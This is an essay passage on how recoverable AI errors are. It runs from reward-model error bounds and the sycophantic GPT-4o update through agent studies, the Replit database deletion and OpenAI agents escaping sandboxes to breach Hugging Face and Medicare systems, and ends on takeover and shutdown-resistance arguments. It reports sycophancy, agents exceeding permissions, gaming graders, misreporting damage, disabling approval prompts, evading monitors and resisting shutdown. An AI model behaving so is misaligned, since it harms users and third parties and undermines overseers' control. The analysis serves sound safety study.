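A low average error does give a guarantee when the sample covers every possible answer well. Let *ε* be the average error and *d* the share of the sample that the rarest possible answer makes up. The error on any one answer is at most *ε*/*d*, since a larger error would by itself push the average above *ε*. The assistant may overrate the answer it picks by this much and underrate the best answer by the same amount, so

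$$\text{regret per request} \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{d}.$$

For a menu of five restaurants, each making up a fifth of the sample, an average error of 0.0012 limits the regret to 0.012. In the example with the dangerous answer, *d* is 1/10,000, and the same average error gives a limit of 24, which is too high to be useful. With 10<sup>500</sup> possible answers, at least one must have a share of 10<sup>−500</sup> or less, so developers could not realistically achieve an average error low enough to make the guarantee useful.

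The drift penalty helps here because it keeps the assistant close to the starting model's answers. If the starting model gives the dangerous answer once in 10,000 times, training with *β* = 1 raises this only to 2.7 times in 10,000. With a weaker penalty, *β* = 0.1, the assistant gives the dangerous answer 69% of the time. Even the stronger penalty would allow about 272 dangerous answers in a million requests of this kind. The heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues describe, discussed in the section on menus, would make matters worse.

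*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can improve an assistant arbitrarily slowly, and more slowly than a much less accurate one, if it gives the assistant's typical answers nearly the same score. Such similar scores provide only a weak signal for favoring good answers over bad ones during training. Developers therefore cannot choose a reward model by its accuracy alone.

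### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval, often by being overly flattering or agreeable. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably increased sycophancy further because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,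 OpenAI wrote that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback.

A small change in how reward signals are weighted can reverse which reply scores higher. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 30% of the total, the frank reply scores 0.71 and the flattering one 0.69. If they make up 40%, the frank reply scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not estimate how much each change contributed, so the exact cause remains uncertain.

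The company had several chances to catch the problem before launch. Its tests on stored questions generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the pre-release checks tested for it. The company launched the model because users liked it, despite the testers' unease, and later said this was "the wrong call".

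OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Engineers monitored it over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, they changed the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday, four days after the first users received the update, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

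### How cheap the error was

OpenAI corrected the problem fairly well, partly because it still had the earlier version. The correction took five days, which was slower than Cloudflare's three hours but faster than the years critics needed to get social media companies to change their feeds.

The flattery had registered as an improvement in the A/B test, but it was so blatant that engineers noticed the problem quickly. If the update had made the model only slightly more flattering, users might have kept rewarding it for months, and each new round of ratings could have made the flattery worse.

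Having many conversations did not protect against the error either, because it was systematic and everyone who used the update was talking to the same model. The error belongs in the term for a faulty objective that Buhl and colleagues added to Christiano's formula.

Each flattering answer probably did most people very little harm, as when a poet heard that a dull sonnet was brilliant. But OpenAI acknowledges that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that the company had not made people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a primary focus. Monday's rollback could not undo decisions users had already acted on, such as the candle-maker's resignation if it came on Saturday.

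OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. This is the right kind of remedy, since the A/B test was measuring the wrong thing. But it makes assistants harder to improve than recommenders were. Yahoo could choose between two algorithms by comparing clicks, while OpenAI now needs people with good judgement to overrule its users.

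### Rare failures among hundreds of millions of users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often users show signs of serious distress. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts two of OpenAI's percentages into numbers of people, based on more than 800 million weekly users. The last row of the table gives the result of the same calculation for emotional attachment.

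| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

These figures do not show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. Many people are in distress whether or not they use a chatbot, and some may get help from one. The groups overlap. The figure for messages about suicide covers both explicit and implicit signs, but the figure for users covers only explicit ones. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change a lot, because rare events are hard to detect. Suppose 70 users in 100,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, and software correctly classifies 99% of users both with and without such signs. It would flag about 69 users who show signs and about 1,000 who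 don't.

Even a small failure rate could affect many people. If ChatGPT gave a seriously harmful answer to 1% of the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal planning, it would harm up to 12,000 people a week. A company could easily overlook those 0.0015% of users in a satisfaction score.

OpenAI looked for such failures and updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to October 3, 2025. OpenAI estimates that answers falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common across several areas of mental health. On a set of especially difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the share of answers that met the standards rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI chose those conversations because models often fail on them, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

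This was a substantial improvement, but the service has so many users that a 65% reduction would still leave 4,200 of the 12,000 people a week in the example above. The standard for judging answers is also uncertain. Clinicians who rated the same answers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so developers who train a model on such ratings can't be sure that the reward is right in the hardest cases.

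OpenAI was slower to address emotional reliance than flattery. In May 2025, it wrote that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its pre-release checks. Nearly six months later, it announced that it was adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. A growing dependence on a chatbot may only become visible over months of private conversation, whereas anyone who read a few answers could see the flattery.

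### The lawsuits over deaths

Families have sued OpenAI over several deaths they blame on ChatGPT. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases discussed in the motion that led to the order were wrongful-death claims, over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. By December the number of coordinated cases had reached 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

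The best-known lawsuit is over Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denies this and argues that, if anything can be called a cause, his misuse of ChatGPT contributed to the harm.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states cite some models' flattery as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement and build dependency. OpenAI describes the April flattery as a mistake in how it combined rewards. The quick rollback supports the company's account of that episode, but a firm that launches whatever users approve of can make people dependent without intending to.

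None of this establishes what ChatGPT did. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, from December 2026, treats whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible as an open question. A federal judge refused to dismiss one suit in April, but the ruling was only about whether it could proceed alongside a similar suit in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

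If the allegations are true, though, some of them show how the usual protections can fail. Users can ignore a recommender's bad suggestion, and they can ignore a chatbot's bad answer if they recognise that it is bad. The parents of Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, allege that in January 2026 GPT-4o gave her a schedule for coming off her medication and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died in February. She apparently had doubts about the plan. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* cites a finding by *The New York Times* that she had expressed concern about it at least 158 times. She raised those concerns with ChatGPT, which allegedly sometimes reassured her instead of urging her to get medical help.

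OpenAI called Wan's death heartbreaking and said that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention. But newer models protect only the people who use them, and GPT-4o stayed in the consumer version of ChatGPT until February 13, 2026, about a day after she died. OpenAI had updated its default model in October, and clinicians judged that the new version gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about mental health. That update concerned mental health, not medication, so it is unclear whether it would have saved her.

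The newer safeguards may also have gaps. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, more than six months after the update. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his family's claim that ChatGPT spent three months reinforcing troubling ideas about life and death. They also say that 23 days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life, and it alerted nobody. Each of its answers about life and death might have looked like ordinary philosophical discussion, so a check on single answers could have missed the danger.

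Other claims concern people who were not using the chatbot and never saw the conversations, so they had no chance to ignore a bad answer. The estate of Suzanne Adams is suing OpenAI in a California state court. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The federal suit that the judge allowed to continue is on behalf of Soelberg's own estate, according to Legal Newsline. People present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, have filed thirty complaints against OpenAI, alleging that it failed to tell police about the suspect's violent conversations. OpenAI disputes their account of how it decided whether to tell them, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

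## Assistants that act with tools

Most of the harms in those lawsuits depended on a person acting on what ChatGPT had written. An agent, meaning an AI system with tools that let it act, can do harm without that step. A chatbot can draft an angry email to a client, but an agent with access to the account can also send it.

A recommender can only show items from its catalog, but an agent can do whatever its tools and permissions allow, so these limit the damage a mistake can cause. An agent that books travel with a card limited to $500 cannot spend more than that, however badly it misjudges its user, but the same agent with the user's banking password could empty the account.

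### What agents do with their tools

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measured how often agents take irreversible actions. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from thousands of customers. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the calls, so Claude classified them.

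Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop.

Going by these figures, most errors by agents still seem to do little harm. But the irreversible actions, 0.8% of the sample, come to about 8,000 calls. If people were involved in those as often as in the rest, about 2,200 had no human in the loop. The true number could be lower if people watch risky actions more closely, or higher because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of involvement as upper limits.

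The researchers also couldn't tell which actions were real. They believe many apparent data thefts were security tests, and they don't know whether the financial trades some agents ordered went through.

Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can run a program to see whether it works. Other uses were rarer and often riskier. On Claude's ten-point scale of risk, moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 4.8, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4. Anthropic expects such uses to become more common.

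### From single calls to whole tasks

An agent may make a hundred tool calls to finish one task. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible action would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^{100} \approx 55\%.$$

The calls are probably not independent, however. An agent that answers customers' emails sends many irreversible messages, while an agent that tidies code may never take an irreversible action. If every task takes 100 calls, and irreversible calls make up 40% of the calls in one task out of fifty and none in the others, the overall share is still 0.8%, but only 2% of tasks contain an irreversible action. Depending on how the irreversible calls cluster, the same average could mean that anywhere from 0.8% to 80% of tasks contain one.

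An irreversible action is not necessarily harmful. Nobody can unsend an email, but most emails say what their senders intended. If one irreversible action in a thousand were a serious mistake, a task of 100 calls, with an average of 0.8 irreversible actions, would contain 0.0008 serious mistakes on average. The risk to one user is small, but a company running a million such tasks a day would cause 800 serious mistakes a day.

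A series of reversible steps can also lead to irreversible harm, as in Christiano's vault example. An agent might find a password, log in to a server and open a folder without changing anything, then publish the folder's contents. Anthropic's researchers had to judge the sampled calls one at a time and could not reconstruct the longer sequences, so their 0.8% figure does not measure how often agents were one step away from serious harm.

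### Approving less and interrupting more

People supervised complex tasks less than simple ones. Some human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and because experienced users, who may set more of the complex tasks, tend to give agents more freedom.

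The second tendency appears in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, users must approve each action, but they can choose to have all actions approved automatically. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used the product about 750 times did it in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

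Human oversight can prevent harm when the person watching has time to intervene. A programmer can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, but if the agent deletes a database in one second, the programmer can only find out afterwards. Agents' longest turns are also getting longer, with the longest one in a thousand going from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January, although the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds.

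Anthropic's staff have a good reason to intervene less in Claude Code's work. Its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Asking for approval takes time on every action but helps only on the rare occasions when the agent is about to do something wrong.

### Tests of mistakes that are hard to reverse

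Developers have tried to measure how often those occasions arise, and OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) provides an early baseline. Operator was an agent that used a web browser by looking at the screen and controlling the cursor and keyboard. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI gave it 100 tasks that users were expected to request, such as shopping and managing email.

In 100 tasks, Operator made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. People could have reversed eight within minutes. The other five were partly irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong item in a food order, and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. With only 100 tasks, the true rate of these more serious mistakes could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%.

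It is hard to judge the harm from an assistant's mistake by looking at the action alone. Anyone can correct a wrong medication reminder in a calendar in seconds, but a user who relies on it may miss a dose before noticing the error.

Newer agents do better, even on harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September 2026, with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested both models in simulated workplaces where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely, though every task had a safe solution. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is instructions about when to ask the user for approval.

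| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Astra took no destructive actions in these tests, but even with the policy in place it made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant cases. A mistaken payment can be as hard to recover as a deleted file.

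OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks, using software to simulate the tools' responses. An automated monitor checked for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. At those rates, a million tasks a day would produce about 630 serious flags a day for Astra and 1,350 for Sol.

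Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so suspecting a test may have made it behave better. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. OpenAI warns that its employees' tasks differ from the public's.

Results can also depend heavily on how a test begins. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives two very different failure rates for that model. In one test it failed 0.8% of the time, down from 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. In another, where testers wrote the beginning of the model's response, it behaved destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. The model improved on both tests, but an agent that rarely starts a destructive action may still continue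 one already begun. Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that its later Mythos 5 model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

An ordinary accident from July 2025 shows how such an error can be recoverable. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), but it deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. The database contained business executives' contact details, and Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days, according to an account quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

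The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that he tried a rollback anyway and it worked. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but in both accounts he got his data back. The Stack points out that, according to Replit's existing documentation, a rollback covers database changes.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, he promised Lemkin a refund and said the company had backups. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

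The loss was small because a copy of the data existed outside the agent's reach and Lemkin ignored the agent's advice. Had he believed the agent, he might have rebuilt his database by hand or abandoned the project, even though the error was recoverable. Engineers can diagnose a recommender's faults from logs that the recommender did not write, but Lemkin first learned of the damage from the agent that had caused it.

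Separating the databases so that the agent has no access to the live one is a better safeguard than asking it to be careful, because the agent then cannot delete the live database, whatever it misunderstands. Rules that keep restricted videos out of the set a recommender can choose from work the same way.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents caused a more serious incident in July 2026, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking an internal test of hacking skills that required them to exploit software flaws to obtain hidden answers. OpenAI had not given them internet access or permission to communicate with each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they found ways to get online and communicate anyway. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI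 never meant to release, and it was running with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for solutions on other companies' systems. From July 11, they ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating. They had read that the grading software would also check whether they had used the intended method, so they kept looking for a way to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the software didn't make the check, so the attack could not have raised their scores. The agents harmed another company in pursuit of a proxy they had misunderstood.

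Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Agents started leaving each other messages on May 12 and had reached the internet by May 26. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance. They repaired the affected service, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and restarted the tests. By July 8 the agents were communicating again.

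According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the part of the incident that took place from July 7 to 13. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI's own account of what went wrong in May and June.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about the company's own systems on July 19, and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack the next day. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had therefore begun to correct the error before OpenAI knew that its own agents had caused it.

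The damage also grew while OpenAI was unaware of it. On July 11 the agents gained a foothold at Hugging Face, and a day later they had extensive control over several groups of its servers. From July 13 they turned back to OpenAI's network and eventually gained full control of a research cluster there. A faulty shopping recommender does about the same harm every hour until someone fixes it, but an intruder can use each success to do greater harm.

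### The Medicare files

A few weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website while doing research on medical spending that OpenAI had assigned it. After failing to obtain non-public data from a health institute, it got into a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* dates the breach to early on June 19, Australian time, or June 18 in California.

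OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10. The company wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, deleted data or kept its access.

The email went to an address for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 23 and told OpenAI's chief executive of Australia's "extreme concern", according to Zimmermann (2026), in *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals*.

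The task, research on medical spending, was harmless, and the known damage appears modest. But nothing in the request indicated that the agent might break into a government server. The possible harm depended on what the agent could reach, which was much more than the task required.

*OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by late September, OpenAI's agents had also accessed data from the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian report from October that draws on Fortune, counts 19 incidents on OpenAI's public list. In one of them, an agent found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to pay for a purchase. The agent had considered whether it had permission, but concluded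 that it could use information it had found in public.

### From minutes to months

OpenAI took much longer to discover these errors than recommender engineers take to correct an ordinary bad suggestion.

| Incident | Date of the action | When OpenAI identified it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From July 11 | July 20 | 9 days |
| Medicare | June 19 | By August 12 | Up to 54 days |
| Cryptocurrency payment | June 26 | September | 67 to 96 days |

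The Australian government waited 83 days for OpenAI's email, but ByteDance's recommendation system, Monolith, could learn from a skipped video within minutes. An agent that acts every ten seconds can take about 78,000 actions in nine days.

The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because platforms were also slow to deal with harms that their metrics missed. A user who skips a video creates a record of the recommender's error, but an agent that breaks into a website may still return a useful answer.

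Automatic grading can reward an agent for breaking into a system. One of OpenAI's agents kept trying after a government site blocked it, and eventually downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. According to Financiarul, the AI model that graded its work marked some answers right and others wrong without consistently flagging the unauthorised access. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has suggested that graders who failed to notice successful cheating may have helped cause the Hugging Face incident, because training makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

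If successful cheating earns a reward, more training makes the agent worse. Some evidence supports this. In a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test environment had become more common and that training had reinforced them. OpenAI does not claim that this caused the attack.

OpenAI has since become faster at reporting breaches. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the Medicare breach at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6. TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, citing the BBC, reports him saying that the company now monitors its tests in real time and raises an alarm if a model uses the internet without permission. Kwon said these changes allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. Faster reporting gives a victim more time to respond, but only after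 the agent has broken in.

### Confirmation, sandboxes, undo and pauses

A confirmation prompt asks for the user's approval before an action takes effect. OpenAI estimates that such prompts reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. In a test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI also made Operator refuse some high-risk tasks, such as bank transfers, and pause on sensitive websites when the user stopped watching.

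An approval prompt helps only if the user notices the mistake. An agent that asks for approval 92% of the time would ask before 920 of 1,000 mistaken actions. Users who catch nine in ten of those mistakes would stop 828, but users who approve half of the requests without reading them would stop at most 460. Users who choose full automatic approval would not see the prompts.

In theory, an agent can reduce this burden by asking only when a situation is unfamiliar, as in the work of Plaut and colleagues. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic cautions that it may not be asking at the right moments.

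Agents that ask for permission can also act without a real answer. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated hacking problems in which the internet seemed to be available by accident. Astra often asked for permission before doing something doubtful, but OpenAI reports that it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated because it recognised that the next step was unauthorised. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

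An agent may even remove the approval prompts. In OpenAI's replay of past coding tasks, a user asked Astra to set up an automatic helper to fix failing tests every hour. Astra gave the helper every permission available, turned off approval for individual actions and started it without asking the user first.

Sandboxes limit what an agent can do, rather than requiring a person to check each action. A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer where an agent can run programs without affecting anything outside. If the isolation holds, an operator can delete the sandbox and start again, so even a terrible action inside it does little harm. OpenAI relied on sandboxes for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. The sandboxes failed because they all had access to a shared service for installing software, and flaws in that service let the agents escape.

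The shared service also let agents in different sandboxes leave each other messages. Buhl and colleagues' safety argument depends on keeping runs separate, but OpenAI's agents passed discoveries from one run to another and divided up the work. Limiting each agent to a few hours would not have prevented this, because a later agent could continue where an earlier one had stopped.

Undo works best for changes to data that somebody has copied, as Lemkin found. It cannot make people forget what they have read or recover data that someone has passed on. It may also fail to end an agent's access. In another incident that Financiarul describes, an agent altered an organisation's internal system and kept its access after the changes were reversed. It also downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data and did not mention any of this to its testers.

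Operators can also stop an agent or pause its training. After the July alert, OpenAI began shutting down the hacking tests, locked away the parameters of the model mainly responsible, and delayed training runs for its most advanced models. While preparing Astra, it paused work that did not meet its new security rules until the work complied. In both cases OpenAI gave up speed for safety, and no agent appears to have stopped it from doing so.

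But a pause only lets developers fix the flaws they identify. OpenAI had also paused its tests in early July, fixed the flaws it knew about, and restarted. Within days, the agents had found new ones.

### Why these incidents support two readings

An optimist can point out that most of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared reversible and that the worst known incidents ended without catastrophe. Lemkin got his data back, and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had seen patients' records. Once OpenAI understood what its agents were doing, it stopped them. The agents behind the Hugging Face attack ran with reduced safeguards, and Astra does better than Sol on most of OpenAI's tests. On this view, agents are going through the same trial and error that improved recommenders, but with more harmful errors.

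The pessimist replies that developers are supposed to be able to make mistakes safely in training and testing, yet these errors had effects outside them. The most capable models also spend their first months in a developer's own systems, so the fact that a model is unreleased doesn't make an accident there less worrying.

Misbehaviour could also become harder to detect. OpenAI monitors agents partly by reading the reasoning they write down before acting, and it reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. OpenAI has sometimes seen Astra avoid detection, mostly when testers told it to try. The company has extended its monitoring to every public use of Astra with tools, but it says that if the trend continued, it would soon have much less confidence in its current monitoring.

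The evidence supports the optimist's view that developers can still stop their agents, but also the pessimist's view that they don't find out about errors in time. Both affect how much harm an error does. OpenAI could at any time have stopped the agent that entered the Medicare service, but for up to 54 days it did not know there was anything to correct.

The agents also harmed people who had not chosen to use them. Russell's economic incentive works only if customers hear about a mistake. Hugging Face noticed its intruders and told the public, but Services Australia learned of its breach only from OpenAI. For nearly three months, no customer, competitor or regulator could have reacted to it. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI supports laws requiring companies to report such incidents. Such a law would make Russell's incentive work better if the company notices the incident and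 someone can still respond.

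## Whether a superintelligence would face unrecoverable decisions

OpenAI's agents did not stop the company from shutting them down. Some researchers fear that a superintelligence would, and their argument has three premises. A superintelligence could do unrecoverable harm in a few actions. Its good behaviour in tests would not show how it would behave once it had that power. And if it resisted correction, its operators would lose the remedy that limits the harm from a recommender's errors. If all three are true, nobody may be able to learn from the first serious failure.

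In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time a system operates at a level of ability where failure would kill everyone. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a century which ideas work. He would accept an imperfect system if it could carry out an enormously difficult engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

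### Whether a few actions would be enough

Yudkowsky imagines a system that emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then pays or persuades someone to mix the results in a beaker. The proteins form a microscopic factory, which builds machines that spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment.

The premise requires only one route to work, so it could hold even if the doubts about the biology are right. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces three lectures that Paul Christiano gave that November. He considers hacking, political persuasion, robots and new weapons. He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems run things as people do now, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. People might survive a takeover, but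 they could not reverse it.

Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, is relatively unworried about extinction from a rogue superintelligence. In *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, Shapira says one crux of their debate is whether intelligence has a fairly low ceiling. If it does, a system could outthink any individual and still lose to a government, which has armies, courts and millions of staff. The possibility of a low ceiling is a good reason to doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence, but it is less reassuring about what one could do if someone built it.

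### What good behaviour in a test shows

Developers cannot train a system by letting it try to kill them and marking the attempt as wrong. Yudkowsky concludes that they must train it while it is too weak to be dangerous, and that its good behaviour must then carry over to conditions it has never met. During the safe training, the system either has no option to overpower its developers or has only a fake one.

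A test provides less evidence of safety if the system can recognise it. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a system would abuse power. A safe system always passes their tests, while a dangerous one that doesn't notice it is being tested fails 10% of the time. If the system passes thirty independent tests, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1% if it could not have noticed them, but stays at 20% if a dangerous system would have recognised every test and behaved well.

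| Tests that a dangerous system recognises | Chance that it fails a given test | Remaining chance that the system is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1.0% |
| Half, at random | 5% | 5.1% |
| All | 0% | 20% |

Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that GPT-6 Astra could tell around half the time that researchers were testing it. She says good behaviour is then no evidence of safety. That is too strong if recognition is random, since thirty passes still cut the risk by about three-quarters (middle row). But recognition probably isn't random. A realistic chance to seize power is the hardest situation to stage, so it may be the test a capable system recognises most reliably.

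A system's behaviour could also change without the system ever having deceived anyone. Yudkowsky's example is human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and for most of prehistory their behaviour served that end well. Then people became clever enough to invent contraception, and the same desires stopped producing that result. This is a single case, and no engineers were inspecting people as natural selection shaped them. Yudkowsky replies that it is the only known case in which an outside process of optimisation has produced general intelligence.

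### Resistance to correction

A system without a survival instinct can still resist being switched off. Suppose an agent earns 10 points if it finishes its task and nothing if its operators shut it down first, and there is a 5% chance that they will. Disabling the off switch raises its expected score from 9.5 to 10, even though the switch is not part of the task.

The designers might try to fix this by rewarding the agent for being shut down. With a reward of 9 points, the agent still does better by preventing a shutdown, and with 11 it does better by provoking one. At exactly 10 it is indifferent, so it has no reason to give up even a hundredth of a point to keep the switch working. Yudkowsky says MIRI looked for but did not find a coherent formula for an agent that would accept a shutdown without trying to cause one.

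He concedes that developers might train a system to accept correction in familiar conditions, but he expects the training to fail elsewhere because it works against the reasoning that makes the system useful. He compares such training to teaching a machine all of arithmetic and also that 222 + 222 = 555.

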